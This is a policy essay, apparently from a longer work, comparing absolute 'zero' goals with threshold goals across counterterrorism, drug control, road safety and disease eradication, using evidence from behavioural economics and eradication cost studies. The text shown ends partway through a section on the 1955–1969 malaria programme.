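# How maximalist goals shape security policy, and what this means for AI risk

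## What a maximalist goal is and how its effects can be judged

A maximalist goal, also called an absolute goal, is a policy aim that only complete success can satisfy, such as zero terrorist attacks, zero cases of a disease or a total ban on a weapon. A government meets a threshold goal once a risk or harm falls below a stated level above zero. Governments have tried both in counterterrorism, drug control, public health and arms control, and people who have run or studied these campaigns disagree about whether aiming for zero helps. The same choice now arises in AI policy, where some proposals would ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and others would use thresholds to manage the risk.

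President Bush vowed to fight until "every terrorist group of global reach has been found, stopped, and defeated" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2001). The UK government's counter-terrorism strategy instead aims to reduce the risk so that people can live "freely and with confidence". This aim is a loose threshold because it has no number, but a home secretary could fairly claim to have met it even in a year with an attack.

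Sara Carter, director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, ends her letter in the office's *National Drug Control Strategy* (2026) with "Our goal is not management. It is victory." By contrast, the first objective in the White House's *2022 Performance Reporting System* (2022) was a threshold of 13 percent fewer overdose deaths by 2025 than in 2020. Similarly, the smallpox campaign aimed for no cases anywhere, whereas a common target for leprosy was fewer than one case per 10,000 people.

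### Slogan, target and rule

An official who promises victory may be working toward a much more modest numerical target. It helps to distinguish slogans, which are worded for an audience, from official targets, against which agencies report their progress, and from binding rules, which are laws that carry penalties.

The American drug strategy has all of these. Its slogan is victory. Its target, according to Dallas Express' *Sara Carter Unveils Trump Plan To Fight Cartels, Cut Overdose Deaths* (2026), is to reduce overdose deaths from 79,384 in 2024 to 71,630 in 2026 and 60,000 in 2029. This is a threshold, and it is not demanding in the near term. The Global Health Advocacy Incubator's *Funding the 2026 National Drug Control Strategy* (2026) cites a provisional federal estimate of 68,632 deaths in 2025, already below the 2026 target. The binding rule is the HALT Fentanyl Act, which puts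 fentanyl-related compounds in Schedule I, the most restrictive class in US drug law.

The rule forbids every unlicensed sale. But a legislature can ban something completely, as it does murder, without expecting zero violations or funding the enforcement needed to prevent them all. So a total ban doesn't settle how much effort the state will put into reaching zero violations, or what it will do when it falls short.

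The gap between slogan and target existed by 1998. That year the UN met under the slogan "A drug free world" (UNGASS on Drugs, *Refreshing Costa's memory*, 2008), but member states pledged only to "significantly reduce" drug supply and demand (United Nations, *States Pledge to Significantly Reduce Demand for and Supply of Illicit Drugs*, 1998).

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted an absolute official goal, Vision Zero, which is that in the long run nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The goal has no date and, according to *National Road Safety Policy in Sweden* by Värnild, Johansson and Tillgren, no specific target for each authority. *How dreams can become reality*, in which the transport administration Trafikverket describes how other countries and companies took up the idea, calls Vision Zero a standpoint and "not a matter of a law or any government decree". Sweden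 also set an interim target of 220 road deaths a year by 2020, and in 2019 it recorded 223. That is a near success against the interim target but a failure against zero. It would be more useful to know how many people would have died under a more modest goal with the same budget, which neither comparison shows.

### What epidemiologists mean by zero

Public health has the most careful vocabulary here. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, set out definitions from a workshop of 1997 that the World Health Organization (WHO) later built into its own recommendations:

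- Control means bringing a disease down to a "locally acceptable level" and working to keep it there. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease.
- Elimination means zero in a defined area. A country can eliminate a disease, as with neonatal tetanus, while the germ that causes it survives. Or it can eliminate the infection itself, as with measles. The work continues in both cases, because the disease could come back.
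- Eradication means a permanent zero worldwide, after which vaccination and other measures can stop.

There is a further category, extinction, for a germ that no longer exists even in a laboratory. Dowdle had no example of it.

Control is a threshold goal, and elimination and eradication are absolute goals. Only eradication allows the work to end. A government that eliminates measles has in effect committed itself to vaccinating even after its own cases reach zero, for as long as measles survives elsewhere.

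Some experts disliked the scheme from the start. About a year after the workshop, a group in a report published by the CDC, the US public health agency, wanted to replace "elimination" with "regional eradication" and require anyone who promised control to set a numerical target. Usage has since become even looser. Khawar, Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, reviewed 55 documents, nearly all from WHO and its partners, and found nine differently named goals covering 27 infectious conditions. By the 1997 definitions, six of the nine were forms of control, including "elimination as a public health problem", "elimination as a public health threat" and the "end" of an epidemic. Two others were elimination proper and one was eradication.

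Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013), in *Towards the endgame and beyond*, describe the public-health-problem kind of goal bluntly, as targets "set for political reasons", and the Carter Center, a charity that works on disease eradication, calls the level "arbitrarily defined". Leprosy is the clearest case. By Khawar and colleagues' account the world eliminated it as a public health problem in 2000. Yet one of the current global targets for leprosy, in Khawar, Donovan and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2023), is to have no more than 62,500 new cases a year. (They issued the correction because their review, which set out to tidy up the terminology, had used "threshold" and "target" interchangeably.)

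Loose wording can do damage if people take it literally. Khawar and colleagues warn that donors or the public may stop paying for the work or taking precautions if they believe a disease has gone. Their example is tuberculosis, which resurged in rich countries in the 1990s after overconfident predictions had led to cuts in public health spending.

### Two rival claims

Supporters of absolute goals say that a promise of zero mobilizes money, attention and cooperation that a promise of "less" would not. Critics say that it leads governments to overreach and gives the people who carry out the policy bad incentives. Dowdle, who considered eradication an ultimate goal of public health, listed effects that support each side. Eradication programmes had a clear objective and endpoint, appealed to funders, highly motivated their staff and even led to dialogue across frontiers during war. But they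 also had higher short-term costs, diverted attention and resources from equally important health problems, and put "excessive, counterproductive pressures" on health workers.

If the mobilization claim is right, funding and staffing should rise after a government adopts an absolute goal, and rise more than they do for comparable problems with modest goals. Countries or agencies that had stayed out should join. Funding should also continue when few cases remain, whereas a programme aiming only at a threshold would expect to lose it at that point. Officials act as though they believe some of this. The UN drug programme set 2008 as the final date for its plan to eliminate coca and opium poppy, and UNGASS on Drugs' *SCOPE* describes the date as an attempt to secure political and financial commitment.

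The simplest version of the claim, that big promises bring big budgets, looks doubtful because an administration can evidently promise victory and ask for less money in the same year. KFF Health News' *Trump’s Drug Strategy Aims To Bolster Addiction Services* reports that some experts found the aims of the 2026 American drug strategy laudable but expected the administration's own actions to hamper them. The administration has proposed cutting more than $222 million from federal prevention programmes and 95 percent from the office that wrote the strategy, according to the Global Health Advocacy Incubator, which campaigns for such funding. Congress will decide the final budget.

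If the critics are right, spending per remaining case should climb well past the point where the same money would do more good elsewhere. Staff under orders to reach zero should report better figures than independent checks find. This is most likely where managers rely on a proxy measure, a countable stand-in for the real aim, such as hectares of coca sprayed or children marked as vaccinated. Suppressed activity should also move to another place, route, method or product, which is called displacement, so that local totals fall while the overall total does not. Threshold campaigns can also have misreporting and displacement, so the critics need to find more of both where the goal is zero.

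The critics would also expect campaigns to continue after success has become unlikely, because the campaigns have no stopping rule, a condition stated in advance that ends a campaign or changes its strategy. Campaigns can also stop too soon. Klepac and colleagues recount that the campaign against yaws, a bacterial disease, ran from 1954 to 1967 and failed after treatment with long-acting penicillin ended prematurely.

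An absolute goal can both mobilize resources and distort how they are used. It could double a programme's budget and cause it to waste a third of the money, and the programme might still achieve more than it would have without the goal. Evidence of one effect, such as a large budget or falsified records, therefore doesn't rule out the other. Goals should be judged by their net effect, which probably differs a good deal between fields.

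A more basic objection is that it is irrational to adopt a goal nobody can reach. *Vision Zero* (Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson, 2007) identifies this as the most common complaint about the Swedish policy. *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) analyses four objections to unattainable goals and offers a cautious defence of such goals. One reply is that a goal only has to be approachable. Political movements have made some progress towards freedom and equality, though nobody expects to secure either completely.

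That reply seems right for road deaths, where each life saved is worthwhile even if other people still die. It is weaker for eradication, because part of the benefit comes only when cases reach zero and vaccination can stop. A campaign that gets 99 percent of the way there has saved many people from illness, but it still has to keep vaccinating.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Governments often adopt absolute goals in emergencies, when they would have spent more with almost any wording of the goal. Emergencies also tend to ease, and people can then credit whatever policy is in force. According to the Office of National Drug Control Policy, American overdose deaths peaked at 107,941 in 2022 and began to fall in late 2023. The 13 percent target dates from 2022, shortly before the decline began, and the promise of victory from May 2026, well after. Someone who carelessly compared the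 years before and after each announcement would credit the threshold goal with starting the decline and the absolute goal with continuing it, though neither may have had much effect.

People also tend to study failures more than successes, which biases the record. A failed war on drugs attracts books and commissions of inquiry, while a campaign that clears a disease from one province and closes its office leaves little to write about. The record for worldwide eradication is more complete. Klepac and colleagues count two successes, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, against earlier failures with hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria. This count is weak evidence about maximalist goals, because the later campaigns learned from the earlier ones and much of the difference in outcomes came from biology. Yellow fever, for example, survives in wild primates, which a bolder goal would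 not have changed.

Comparing success rates across fields is risky because planners also choose which problems to set absolute goals for. In 1993 an international task force evaluated more than 80 infectious diseases and judged six of them eradicable, Dowdle reports. Absolute goals will look more effective than they are if experts reserve them for the easiest problems, and less effective if politicians adopt them when a problem seems desperate, as may happen with drugs and terrorism.

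Randomization would solve most of this, but no government has assigned absolute and threshold goals to its campaigns by lot. For eradication it would be impossible even in principle, since the campaign covers the whole world and leaves no comparison group. The available evidence is weaker, and varies in how much it can establish about cause. From strongest to weakest:

1. Experiments. Researchers can randomly assign people to read different wordings of a goal and compare their answers. This deals with the emergency problem, but what it measures is usually an opinion formed in a few minutes. Whether a legislature will keep paying for ten years is another matter.
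2. Quasi-experiments. Here a border, a date or an accident of law separates otherwise similar places or groups, and researchers compare them. The result is only as good as the similarity. These studies also tend to test one measure, such as crop spraying, and not the goal behind it.
3. Before-and-after comparisons. Across 14 countries that adopted numerical road-safety targets, road deaths fell overall once the targets were in place. That is encouraging, though a country worried enough to set a target might have built safer roads anyway.
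4. Official evaluations. Their writers often have access to records that outsiders never see. They may also work for, or depend on, the agency under review, so an admission of failure deserves more weight than a report of success.
5. Case histories. These can establish the order of events and what officials believed when they decided. They are a poor guide to how often something happens, and for rare events such as arms-control negotiations there may be little else to go on.

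## Why a goal of zero attracts support

Part of the appeal of zero comes from the way people weigh probabilities. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) found that people give too much weight to outcomes that are certain compared with those that are only probable, and called this the certainty effect. In one problem, 80 percent of respondents chose a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds over an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65 percent chose a 20 percent chance of 4,000 over a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Someone who weighed probabilities in proportion would have made the same choice both times.

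The effect applies to harms too. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that most people playing Russian roulette would pay more to remove the only bullet from the revolver than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three, although each purchase lowers the chance of death by one in six.

### Paying for the last step

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, surveyed more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina. Interviewers showed each shopper a made-up insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner, said it caused 15 injuries of each of two kinds per 10,000 bottles, and asked how much extra the shopper would pay for safer versions. People without young children would pay an average of $1.04 more for a $10 bottle of insecticide if both rates fell from 15 to 10. They would pay only another $0.34 to go from 10 to 5,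 as one would expect if people value each further improvement less. But they would pay another $2.41 to go from 5 to 0, about seven times as much as for the previous reduction.

Shoppers would also pay to eliminate one kind of injury while the other stayed at 15. They offered $2.05 to end inhalation poisonings and $1.85 to end skin poisonings, which together is about the same as the $3.78 they offered for a completely safe bottle. So shoppers seem to pay a premium for eliminating a named risk, even if the product is still dangerous in another way. If voters think like this, a government could win extra support by picking a narrow enough risk and promising to end it.

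Paying extra to eliminate a risk entirely isn't necessarily a mistake. Viscusi and colleagues point out that someone who buys a perfectly safe product can stop worrying about it, and that peace of mind has value. They also offer explanations that involve error, for example that people overestimate small risks and therefore the benefit of eliminating them. The payments in the study were also hypothetical.

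Zero-risk bias is the tendency to value removing a risk completely above a larger reduction that leaves some risk. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, looked for it in a postal survey of legislators, judges, company executives, economists, environmentalists and experts on waste policy. In their example, leaking landfills cause eight cases of cancer a year in a larger city and four in a smaller one. The money available will pay for only one of these plans:

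| Plan | Larger city | Smaller city | Cases prevented each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean up both | 8 to 4 | 4 to 2 | 6 |
| Completely clean up the smaller city's landfill | 8 to 7 | 4 to 0 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 8 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 6 |

Over ten years, the complete cleanup would leave ten more people with cancer than either of the other plans. Yet 42 percent of respondents did not rank it last, and 11 percent ranked it first. Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed this bias most often, and economists and waste experts showed it least often.

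This result is less damning than it sounds, because most respondents ranked the complete cleanup last, and someone ranking the plans at random would have failed to do so two times in three. In another version, where all the plans prevented six cases, only 18 percent ranked the complete cleanup first. The finding about legislators is especially shaky because only 104 of the 1,170 contacted replied, and staff could answer for them. The survey is good evidence that a sizeable minority will accept more cancer cases to reduce one risk to zero, but not that most people will. Among the insecticide buyers, by contrast, 65 percent valued the last step to zero more than the step before it. They were giving up only their own (hypothetical) money, whereas the landfill question explicitly showed respondents the extra cancer cases.

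### Fear and probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. His clearest evidence is a study by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to get out of an experiment. If it might cost them $20, the median answer was $1 for a 1 percent chance and $18 for a 99 percent chance. If it might give them a painful but not dangerous electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10 between the same two chances.

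Someone who fears an attack regardless of how likely it is will get little comfort from a government that cuts the chance from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. A promise that there will be no attack addresses that fear directly.

Sunstein's own experiment gave a less clear result. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Making the risk ten times larger raised the average from $71 to $194 when the question described the cancer plainly, and from $133 to $241 when the description was gruesome. Sunstein had predicted that the size of the risk would matter less with the gruesome description. The percentage increase was less than half as large in that version, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the dollar increases were nearly the same.

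Some research that Sunstein reviews could even support the case for a threshold goal. People deciding whether to insure against unlikely disasters tend to treat a risk below a certain level as if it were zero, and will pay little or nothing to cover it. They seem to sort situations into safe and unsafe. If so, a threshold might satisfy voters as well as zero would, provided it brought the risk low enough for them to stop noticing it. The British aim of letting people live "freely and with confidence" fits this idea quite well. But one vivid attack can make people notice the risk again.

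Sunstein accepts that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign a probability to the outcome.

### Why officials promise zero

An official who sets a threshold above zero has to say how many deaths are acceptable and defend that number, which a goal of zero avoids. Zero is also a safer promise than it looks, because nobody can miss a goal that has no deadline. Rosencrantz (2006), in *Rational policy goals*, makes this point about Sweden's Vision Zero, noting that it will never be too late to achieve the goal and that a government that misses an interim target can always set an easier one.

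Going back on the promise may be harder. The Greensboro interviewers also asked shoppers to consider a product that raised injuries of each kind from 15 to 16 per 10,000 bottles. Among insecticide users without young children, 77 percent said the product would be too risky to buy at any discount. Voters who have been promised zero might react the same way to a minister who proposes a threshold, if they think the minister is agreeing to new deaths. This is a guess, because the shoppers were judging an insecticide rather than a government policy.

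In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) set out a theory of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. A speaker, usually a political leader, says that something threatens the existence of the state, the nation or something else people value. The speaker then argues that normal politics is too slow or too weak to deal with the threat, and asks for measures people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy, detention without trial or emergency spending.

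So far the speaker has only made what the theory calls a securitizing move. Securitization succeeds if the relevant audience accepts the claim, which is more likely when the speaker has authority and the threat resembles things that people already consider dangerous. Terrorism is a promising subject for such a speaker because, as Sunstein (2003) suggests in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, people are often far more concerned about it than about statistically larger everyday risks.

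A successful securitizing move probably makes threshold goals harder to defend, because it is awkward to tell people that something could destroy their country and then propose to tolerate a small amount of it. Securitization theory doesn't say that exceptional measures must aim at zero, though. Buzan and his co-authors were wary of securitization and generally preferred to bring issues back into normal politics.

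Critics often say the theory is vague about who the audience is and how much agreement is enough. This matters in practice because a president may need only a majority in the legislature to get emergency powers, but may also need the public's agreement to keep a campaign going for a decade.

### How staff respond to very hard goals

In *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, Locke and Latham (2002) reviewed 35 years of psychological research on how goals affect workers. They concluded that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. A goal directs their attention, makes them try harder and for longer, and leads them to look for better methods. In a field study by Latham and Baldes (1975), drivers were loading logging trucks to only about 60 percent of the legal weight limit. After they got a goal of 94 percent,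 they were soon loading to around 90 percent.

Hard goals improve performance only if people are committed to them and get feedback on their progress, and performance levels off once people reach the limit of their ability. When people are still learning a complex job, a demanding target for results can make them do worse, and a goal for what to learn works better. This research therefore supports hard, reachable targets, such as filling a truck to 94 percent, more than it supports a goal of zero, because no police officer can guarantee a year without an attack.

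*The Paradox of Stretch Goals* (Sitkin, See and colleagues, 2011) argues that stretch goals, which seem impossible given what an organization can currently do, can shake people out of their routines. This works mainly in organizations that have recently done well and have resources to spare, because they can absorb failed experiments. Struggling organizations are more tempted to adopt stretch goals but less likely to benefit from them. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not test it. If the argument is right, governments are poorly placed to benefit from such goals, because they often promise victory when a problem is getting worse and the agencies responsible are already overloaded.

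Hard goals also tempt people to cheat. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004), students made words out of jumbled letters and scored their own work. Those who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than those who had been trying to do their best, whether or not they were offered money for reaching the goal. The temptation was strongest for those who had only just missed. A programme that aims for zero and has three cases left is also just short of its goal, possibly for years. Falsified reports do turn up in real campaigns.

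Schweitzer, Ordóñez and two colleagues went further in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009). They argued that managers set goals too freely, and that this systematically leads people to neglect whatever a goal leaves out, take excessive risks, cheat, and lose interest in the work for its own sake. One of their examples was the retailer Sears, which gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour. The staff responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs.

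Locke and Latham wrote an angry reply in the same journal. They said the article relied on anecdotes instead of reviewing the research systematically. They also said the harm came from badly chosen goals and weak controls, which goal-setting researchers had already warned about. They have a point about the anecdotes, which can't show how often goals backfire. But their remedy, choosing goals better, helps less when the goal is absolute. A manager can lower a sales quota that is driving staff to cheat, but a government can't relax a goal of zero without giving it up.

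### When an unreachable goal is still rational

In *When is a goal rational?* (2005), Edvardsson and Hansson offer a test for whether a goal helps to bring about its own achievement. The goal should be precise, so that people know what they are aiming for; evaluable, so that they can tell how close they are; approachable, so that they can get closer; and motivating, so that they want to. Goals can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser extent, and none requires a goal to be reachable.

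Rosencrantz applied the test to Vision Zero and found several weaknesses. The goal is precise about direction and level but has no date. Officials can evaluate it by counting deaths and serious injuries, but deaths had fallen since 1997 while serious injuries had not, and the goal gives no way to weigh one against the other. It is easy to approach, since there are many ways to make roads safer. It was unclear whether it motivates people, because a very large gap between a goal and actual performance can discourage them from trying to close it. Rosencrantz nevertheless concluded that Vision Zero met all the criteria at least minimally and was therefore rational. Rosencrantz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the following year.

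That seems fair, but the standard is low. The test is only whether a goal moves people towards it, not whether they could do more good by pursuing something else. The goal of completely cleaning up the smaller city's landfill would pass easily. President Bush's 2001 vow would do worse, because without an agreed list of terrorist groups "of global reach" nobody can say how many are left.

Sweden's experience also suggests that interim targets need as much care as the vision. The first target was at most 270 road deaths in 2007, half the starting level. According to Rosencrantz, there were still 440 deaths in 2005, and Sweden missed the target. Trafikverket reports that evaluators mainly blamed a shortage of effective measures. They also found that the target "lacked a firm foundation" because those who set it had neither consulted the parties involved nor obtained their commitment.

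### From the laboratory to government

Most of these experiments record one person's answer to one question, but a government's decision has to get through budgets, committees, opponents and courts. Any bias could grow or fade during that process.

Environmental policy offers some evidence that public fears affect what governments do. *Science, Values, & Risk* says that the US Environmental Protection Agency was spending most of its budget on hazardous waste, mainly because the public saw abandoned waste sites as the country's most serious environmental threat. The agency's technical experts thought other hazards deserved higher priority. Baron and colleagues suggest that zero-risk bias may be one reason Superfund, the federal programme for these sites, required complete cleanups.

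But some of the survey's respondents may have cared more about making polluters pay than about reaching zero. Fifty-one percent would rather make a company clean up its own harmless waste than have it spend the same money on a dangerous site left by a company that had gone out of business.

Governments also have safeguards against ignoring probability that a shopper in a mall does not. Sunstein points to American court decisions that required the workplace safety agency to show a "significant" risk before regulating, and struck down an environmental rule because its costs were out of proportion to its benefits. He also expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see the costs of ignoring it. Support for a goal of zero should therefore be weaker in a budget debate than in an opinion poll, and weaker still if the budget shows what else the money could buy.

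The findings on staff have been tested directly in government at least once. Elvik (1993) compared the road-safety records of Norwegian counties in the 1980s. Counties with numerical targets reduced their accident rates more than counties with purely verbal ones, and those with highly ambitious numerical targets did best, as Locke and Latham would predict. But the counties that cared most about safety may simply have chosen the most ambitious targets, and even a highly ambitious target is not the same as a target of zero.

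## When eradication is worth more than control

The strongest economic argument for an absolute goal is that eradication, unlike control, lets the work end. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* therefore treats eradication as an investment whose "dividend" is all the vaccinations that future generations will not need.

Suppose control costs $100 million a year and the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value compared with money today, is 5 percent. Paying that amount every year forever has a present value of $100 million ÷ 0.05, or $2 billion, so ending the payments for good is worth $2 billion before counting any illness prevented. With a 50 percent chance of success, the attempt is worth $1 billion, and a government could reasonably spend up to that much on top of its normal control budget. If success would take ten years, the figure drops to about $610 million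 because the savings start later.

A threshold goal has no such payoff. Halving cases prevents illness, but the $100 million is still due next year. People who pay extra for the last step to zero may be overvaluing it when they are buying an insecticide, but with an eradicable disease that step can be worth more than the one before.

### How much vaccination stops a disease

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. If a fraction p of the population is immune, each case infects (1 − p) × R0 others on average. The disease dies out if that number stays below 1, which happens when p stays above 1 − 1/R0.

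Common estimates of R0 for smallpox run from about 3.5 to 6, so the immunity threshold is between 71 and 83 percent. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, puts R0 at about 6 for polio and says it can be more than twice as high for measles, in which case at least 92 percent of people must be immune. If the vaccine sometimes fails, even more people need it. Barrett cites an effectiveness of about 80 percent for measles vaccine, so vaccinating everyone once would not be enough.

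The formula assumes that people mix evenly, but a country can be above the threshold on average and still have outbreaks if unvaccinated families live near each other or use the same schools.

People acting on their own will not reach the threshold either. As coverage approaches it, an unvaccinated person's risk of infection approaches zero. Vaccination always takes some time, and the smallpox vaccine killed a few of every million people who received it. At some point it becomes reasonable for an individual to skip vaccination and rely on everyone else to get vaccinated. Governments therefore have to step in whether they want control or eradication.

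### Why permanently high coverage is a poor bargain

If a government holds immunity at 80 percent against a disease with a herd immunity threshold of 83 percent, it pays nearly as much each year as it would for eradication, but it can never stop. A few more points of coverage, kept up for a few years, would eliminate the disease and let the government stop paying.

Barrett and Hoel (2003), in *Optimal Disease Eradication*, derive a general version of this result from a model of how a disease changes over time. When eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and a permanently high rate is never best. Under special conditions, the best policy is either to eradicate the disease or to vaccinate nobody.

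Eradication is feasible only if the vaccine can stop transmission in the least favourable place on Earth, no animal harbours the germ, and governments can stop vaccinating afterwards. The result also describes what is best for the world as a whole, since a single country still has to guard against imported cases. Barrett concludes that the best candidates for eradication are the diseases rich countries have already eliminated, because those countries are paying for very high coverage anyway.

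In Barrett's 2003 model, when the choice between control and eradication is close, a higher R0 strengthens the case for eradication, because a more contagious disease does more harm if it survives. Epidemiologists usually prefer to attempt eradication of diseases with a low R0, because the threshold is easier to reach. The model's result is hard to accept as practical advice because it assumes that every vaccination costs the same. The last few percent of children often live in war zones or remote villages, and a disease like measles can't be eradicated without reaching most of them.

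### The country that does least

Eradication succeeds only if every country passes the threshold. This makes it a weakest-link problem, in which one non-participant can undo everyone else's success. Botswana, for example, eliminated smallpox but then got it back from South Africa.

Barrett uses game theory to work out when countries will cooperate. Sometimes each country would benefit from eliminating the disease if all the others did too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and countries in one mainly need reassurance that the others will do their part. An organization like WHO can help by monitoring progress and publishing what it finds.

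In other cases the last country has no such incentive. Its neighbours' success has already reduced its risk of importing infections, so eliminating the disease may cost it more than it gains, even if the rest of the world would benefit enormously. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody has to pay or compel the last country to act. WHO has no power to punish a state that refuses. Barrett therefore concludes that eradication will generally require strong international institutions. Such institutions are rare, which is a problem for supporters of absolute goals.

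Payment is more promising than compulsion. For a rich country that has eliminated a disease at home, paying for control abroad is essentially aid, but paying for eradication is an investment, because the country can then stop vaccinating its own people. The United States saved about $150 million a year once smallpox was gone, which is worth about $5 billion at a discount rate of 3 percent. International funding for the campaign totaled about $100 million, so the United States would have made about fifty times its money even if it had paid for all of it.

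### Estimating the price of zero

Few diseases offer returns like that. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015) reviewed 43 economic studies and found that elimination or eradication was a good investment compared with control for some diseases but not others. One of those studies, on malaria in eight countries, estimated a 0 to 42 percent chance that elimination would cost less than control over 50 years. Elimination might still be worthwhile for the health gains, but governments should not expect it to pay for itself.

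Kim, Sicuri and Tediosi (2015), in *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis*, made a more favourable estimate for river blindness, a parasitic disease that blackflies spread, mostly in Africa. Health workers and village volunteers fight it by handing out a drug, ivermectin, once or twice a year. The estimates cover Africa from 2013 to 2045:

| Goal | Total cost | Part that governments and donors pay | Surveillance, within that part |
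|---|---|---|---|
| Control | $4.3 billion | $640 million | $47 million |
| Elimination where conditions allow | $2.9 billion | $650 million | $215 million |
| Eradication | $2.7 billion | $649 million | $242 million |

The more ambitious goals look much cheaper overall, but a government would pay roughly the same in all three cases. Almost all of the saving is in ivermectin, which its manufacturer, Merck, donates, and in volunteers' unpaid time.

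The comparison also partly reflects the value of good surveillance. Under the control scenario, most countries treat people for at least 25 years before checking whether they can stop, whereas under the other two they monitor regularly and stop sooner. A control programme with better monitoring might achieve some of the same saving. Kim and colleagues also assumed that the disease would not return after treatment ended and that political unrest would not interrupt the work. Even so, they expected the cost per treatment under the eradication scenario to rise from $1.50 in 2030 to $3.90 near the end, when most of the remaining patients would live in difficult places.

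*Economic evaluation of disease elimination* (Antillon, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that falling just short of elimination could be the worst outcome, because a government has then diverted money from other diseases and still can't stop spending. The paper proposes a way to price the attempt that accounts for the chance of failure. A planner starts with the strategy that gives the best value in health terms and compares it with one that is more likely to eliminate the disease. The planner then subtracts the value of the additional health gains from the difference in cost. The remainder is the "premium of elimination", the money that only the goal of elimination can justify.

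They applied this to sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies spread and which is almost always fatal without treatment, in three regions of the Democratic Republic of Congo. In one region, the existing screening programme had no chance of ending transmission by 2030, but adding fly control made success practically certain. Fly control would cost $709,800 more over 20 years and save 2,754 years of healthy life. A planner willing to pay $100 per healthy year could justify $275,400 of that on health grounds, leaving a premium of $434,400 for ending transmission. At $300 per healthy year, the premium disappears because the health gains alone justify the full cost.

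Another region already had a 42 percent chance of ending transmission with existing screening. Fly control would again make success almost certain, but the health gains were much smaller. Even with a year of healthy life valued at $500, the strategy most likely to succeed carried a premium of $472,000. At that rate, the same money could save about 940 years of healthy life from other diseases. Antillon and colleagues don't say whether elimination is worth the premium, but their method requires a minister who promises it to put a value on it.

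### Smallpox

Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. It infected only humans, so it could not persist in animals. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, which people with no medical training could recognize from a photograph. It spread fairly slowly, mostly through close contact with people who were already visibly ill, and survivors were usually immune for life. A single dose of vaccine gave good protection for years, and the freeze-dried version survived tropical heat.

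WHO's member states adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959 but made limited progress until they launched an intensified programme in 1967, when the disease still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people a year. The initial plan relied on vaccinating at least 80 percent of the population in each affected country. This worked in much of Africa but less well on the Indian subcontinent, where people lived closer together and the virus could keep circulating among the millions the vaccinators missed.

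In late 1966, a shortage of smallpox vaccine in eastern Nigeria led William Foege, an American doctor, and his team to look for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around them. Transmission in the area stopped within months, although a large share of the population had never had the vaccine. The method, called surveillance and containment, gradually became the core of the global campaign. Health workers searched for cases, isolated the patients, traced everyone they had met, vaccinated those contacts and their neighbours, and watched for new cases. It helped that vaccination within a few days of exposure could still prevent or weaken the disease.

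The formula 1 − 1/R0 gives the coverage needed when vaccination is spread evenly across a population. Containment vaccinates the people the virus would reach next, so it can succeed with much lower coverage. But it works only if searchers can find cases quickly. In India they went from house to house across the whole country, and the last case there occurred in 1975. The last natural case in the world was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

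Barrett estimates that eradicating smallpox brings benefits of about $1.35 billion a year, so it took about a month to recover the one-off $100 million in international funding. With a 3 percent discount rate, the ratio of benefits to costs is about 450 to 1. This somewhat overstates the return, because international donors paid only about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox in developing countries. Including the rest lowers the ratio to around 150 to 1, which is still very high. The benefits were also widely shared, with India gaining about as much as the United States, though mainly from avoided infections rather than avoided vaccinations.

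Smallpox eradication attracted little money despite these high returns. The first budget, of $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, passed by two votes, and in the first seven years donors gave a total of less than $200,000 a year in cash. D.A. Henderson, who led the campaign, wrote that it succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins". Barrett suggests that each rich country hoped others would pay, and that the benefits were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them. Donors also remembered that WHO had recently promised to eradicate malaria and had not done so.

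### Malaria, 1955 to 1969

The Global Malaria Eradication Programme began in 1955 with the approval of an overwhelming majority of WHO's members. It relied on DDT, which kept killing mosquitoes for months after workers sprayed it on the walls of houses, whereas earlier insecticides needed weekly spraying.

Supporters had a reasonable argument for trying to eradicate malaria quickly. Mosquitoes in Greece had developed resistance to DDT by 1951, and during a slow control programme the world's best weapon against malaria might stop working before the disease was gone. Critics doubted that eradication could work in places with few roads and no public health service. They also feared that people would lose their immunity during the campaign and be in greater danger if it lapsed.

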